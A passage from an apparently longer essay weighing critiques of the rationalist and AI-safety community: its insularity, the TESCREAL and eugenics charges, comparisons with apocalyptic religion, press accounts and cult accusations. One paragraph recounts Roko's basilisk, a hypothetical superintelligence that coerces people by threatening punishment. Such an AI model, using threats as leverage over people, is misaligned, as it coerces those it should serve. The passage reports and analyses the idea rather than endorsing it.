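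A defender could also note that cancer research has its own journals, funders, prizes and jargon, and that these are no evidence that cancer is imaginary. Critics would have to show that the community rewards people for their conclusions or keeps out good objections before the description counts as a criticism. There is some reason for concern. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites Ahmed and colleagues on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose attempts to break their own systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building a separate intellectual world, safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

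The critics aren't free of this problem either. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* edited by Burrell and Metcalf (*Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, 2024). Metcalf told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people. The editors therefore arranged a more "supportive" process in which contributors reviewed one another's work. This may have protected good research from hostile reviewers, but it can also lead a close-knit group to reinforce its shared views.

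### Transhumanism and eugenics

Gebru and Torres (2024) offered a more ambitious explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the same issue of *First Monday*. They placed rationalism in a family of seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years inside the movement, partly working on AI safety. They argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from this family, and that its values are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

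Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Finney all took part in the Extropian and transhumanist discussions of the 1990s. Max More's 1998 version of the Extropians' principles listed seven, including "Intelligent Technology" and "Rational Thinking". LessWrong's two subjects therefore appeared together in a transhumanist creed more than a decade before the site opened. This is probably the best evidence outsiders have contributed on why the two were joined, because it shows that Yudkowsky didn't have to invent the combination.

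The connection with eugenics is longer and weaker. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, and two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and Huxley saw the two projects as related. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Some ugly evidence from the early community is a 1996 message to the Extropians list, in which Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023.

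A message like that matters for judging the influential person who wrote it, but it can't show that a whole movement inherited the attitude from Huxley, since people could have picked up racism from many other sources. A fair test would compare people who work on AGI with engineers of similar age and background who have never heard of transhumanism. If the two groups held the same prejudices, the movement's intellectual descent from Huxley would explain very little about them.

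The science-fiction writer Charles Stross traced transhumanism to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who hoped science would raise the dead. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong reader answered that these roots mattered only if modern transhumanists shared some of Fedorov's mistaken beliefs. Another, who had little sympathy for transhumanism, enjoyed the history but called the argument "guilt-by-association".

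In 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute, objected that Gebru and Torres ignore transhumanism's left wing and use one acronym for philosophies that contradict one another. Ozy Brennan, who had helped analyse LessWrong's 2013 survey, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that Torres treats the seven philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Torres had conceded part of this to Hendrix, saying that many employees of AI companies reject the ideology or don't know how close they are to it.

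Torres also told Hendrix that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now." Some facts support this claim. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, as *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) recounts, and Google bought the company less than four years later for $650 million. But researchers wanted to build machines with general intelligence long before the Extropians existed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Worry about such machines is just as old. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the culture of AI safety partly to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, whose founder Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines could escape the limits of their designers.

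Torres makes a better point about vocabulary. Transhumanists often count our descendants as "humanity" even if those descendants are machines or redesigned people, so our species could vanish without what they would call human extinction. The usual definition of existential risk also includes losing most of humanity's potential, and readers who don't want a future of digital minds have no reason to see the loss of that future as a catastrophe. They may still care whether a machine kills everyone now alive, which is a disaster under any definition. Metcalf went too far when he told Hendrix that for transhumanists "existential risk is humans continuing to exist."

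The ideological account also doesn't explain well who became afraid of superintelligence. Yudkowsky was a transhumanist before and after he came to fear it, and Hanson, who came from the same mailing lists, never shared his alarm about a sudden takeover. Transhumanism led all these people to think about superintelligence, but they needed something else to decide whether it was dangerous.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

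In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a better one, where they would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil disliked the limits of the body and expected people to leave theirs for machines. According to an essay for the Social Science Research Council, both kinds of story also require a period of upheaval before paradise.

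Yudkowsky's account of AI has some of these features. A very powerful being arrives, its character determines whether the future is wonderful or humanity goes extinct, and a small group knows about it in advance. But the faithful in the Book of Revelation already know who will win, whereas Yudkowsky came to believe that humanity would lose unless somebody solved a hard technical problem first.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, examined an episode where the resemblance is much closer. In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. The threat would give them a reason to help now. It applied only to people who had thought of it, so reading the post could put someone in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years. He later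 said he had never thought the argument worked, but that someone who believed it shouldn't have published it.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler relates the affair to older religious arguments such as Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the reward is infinite and belief requires little sacrifice. She calls the expectation of a superintelligent being with its own purposes an example of "implicit religion", a secular commitment that works like a religious one. She found the case striking because the community saw human rationality as opposed to religion. Her evidence shows that some members could frighten one another with the idea of a godlike machine, but not how many were frightened or whether this kind of fear had brought anyone to the site.

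Other writers have gone further and called the belief itself a form of faith. The logician Selmer Bringsjord (2011), writing with Alexander Bringsjord, took the New Testament's definition of faith as being certain of what we do not see and applied it to the Singularity, an event that is both momentous and invisible to us. By that test alone, a scientist who expects the sea to flood Bangladesh in 2090 also has faith. The two beliefs differ in how good the evidence is, so one has to examine the argument about AI before deciding whether belief in it is religious.

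Tara Isabella Burton, a novelist and journalist with a doctorate in theology, was more interested in what people got out of belonging. Her book *Strange Rites* (2020) treats techno-utopianism as one of several new faiths competing for Americans who have left the churches. In a 2023 essay for *The New Atlantis*, she reported on former rationalists who had found reason insufficient and turned to ritual, meditation and magic. Her reporting supports the idea that some people wanted a purpose and a community as much as better beliefs. The New York group had set out to provide something like this, and in 2011 one of its members, Raymond Arnold, began holding a secular winter solstice ceremony with songs and speeches about humanity's future. But many of the people Burton met had moved away from rationalism, so their experiences don't explain much about why others stayed and worked on AI.

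Scholars can test the religious comparison against the community's record. Apocalyptic groups usually expect the end soon, preferably within their own lives. In 2013, LessWrong survey respondents gave a median date of 2089 for the Singularity, when a reader who was then 27 would be 103. Such groups are also supposed to become more fervent after a prophecy fails. That idea comes from Leon Festinger's 1956 study of a small Chicago group that expected a great flood, but in 2025 Thomas Kelly used archival records to argue that Festinger's account was badly misleading, so the idea is a weak basis for a test. One might also expect a sect to silence its critics. Yudkowsky suppressed Roko's post, but Karnofsky published his attack on the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, and the institute's director agreed with much of it.

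If the comparison holds, it is a reason for caution. Suppose a hundred earlier groups announced the end of the world and all were wrong. A rule from Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the next group a 1 in 102 chance of being right. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record can contain only failures. Most of those groups also relied on scripture or visions, so predictions based on a physical mechanism, such as warnings about nuclear war, belong in a separate list.

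The comparison therefore helps in judging how far to trust believers, but hardly helps in predicting what machines will do. When Horgan asked why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Muehlhauser had given a similar answer to the charge that AI had replaced his lost religion. That answer is fair, but critics can also fairly apply the Sequences' own test for wishful thinking to the community.

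### What reporters saw, and what members disputed

In July 2012 the *New York Observer* published "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", Nitasha Tiku's article about the New York rationalists, which gave a lot of space to their parties and relationships. Members argued about it in *Article about LW Faith Hope and Singularity*. One complained that the reporter had come to a private party and talked to people without saying who she was. Another thought the article was remarkably respectful, because "almost nothing in the piece is false". A third, who donated to the Singularity Institute, said it covered most of the things he donated in spite of. He worried that it would encourage people to see a cult, which he called a "phyg", the same word with each letter shifted thirteen places in the alphabet.

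They disagreed more about how typical the events were than about what had happened. Members from Toronto, Waterloo, London and Edinburgh said that the article didn't describe their groups. One of them thought it was close to a tabloid account of Berkeley, and that Berkeley and New York were very different from everywhere else. A reporter who visits those two places will find a close-knit subculture, but most of the thousand or so people who answered LessWrong's survey that year probably used the site mainly for reading.

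Outsiders also encountered rationality and AI risk together more often than CFAR's official neutrality would suggest. At the 2012 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, CFAR's president, Julia Galef, spoke in front of a giant image from *Blade Runner* to engineers, hedge fund analysts and defence contractors, according to a report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. A writer for Harper's (2015) took up CrossFit, tinkered with his diet and tried to read LessWrong, which he found "written as if for aliens", before attending a conference on cybernetic immortality. For readers like him, rationality was one of several self-improvement projects associated with the Singularity.

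The most sympathetic book by an outsider is *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) by Tom Chivers, a British science journalist who took the arguments seriously and explained them at length. It begins with a remark by Paul Crowley, the reader who had questioned Karnofsky in 2010, that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Chivers found the reasoning hard to fault but couldn't quite believe it. Anna Salamon then led him through a CFAR exercise for reconciling an argument with a gut feeling, and he became upset. The exercise was meant to improve his thinking, but it made an argument he already knew more vivid without adding any evidence. Chivers, however, described it as an honest attempt to find out what he believed.

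Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, is much harsher about the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks their ideas appeal to Silicon Valley because they turn every problem into a technical one, are profitable and promise an escape from death. Chivers and Becker agree about much of the history, including the transhumanist mailing lists, but disagree about whether runaway machine intelligence is a serious possibility, which a better history of the movement wouldn't settle.

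Some disputes are only about emphasis. When *The New Yorker* published *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called it honest and balanced, while Crowley, who appears in it, objected mainly that it dwelt on the people and not their ideas. Accounts of the community's origins also differ without conflicting, because they date different things. Ahmed and colleagues date the community as a network from the early 2000s, members tend to start with a body of writing, the Sequences, and Gebru and Torres trace a set of hopes back to Huxley.

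Whether the community is a cult depends partly on the facts and partly on how "cult" is defined. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, told The New York Times that it wouldn't take much more to make it one, given the billions of dollars at stake and the lives transformed by an eccentric vision. Money and influence are poor criteria, since a successful political party has both. A more useful test is whether people can disagree or leave without being punished, and the answer seems to differ between websites, workshops and shared houses.

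Members and critics agree about the rationality training more than one might expect. By about 2014, people who had attended CFAR's workshops often said the main benefit was the friends they made. Other researchers also repeated experiments and failed to reproduce several psychological findings that had excited people when Yudkowsky was writing, such as the claim that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Members gave up many of those claims, but this didn't make them less worried about AI, so their worry evidently rested on something other than the psychology that had brought many of them to the site.
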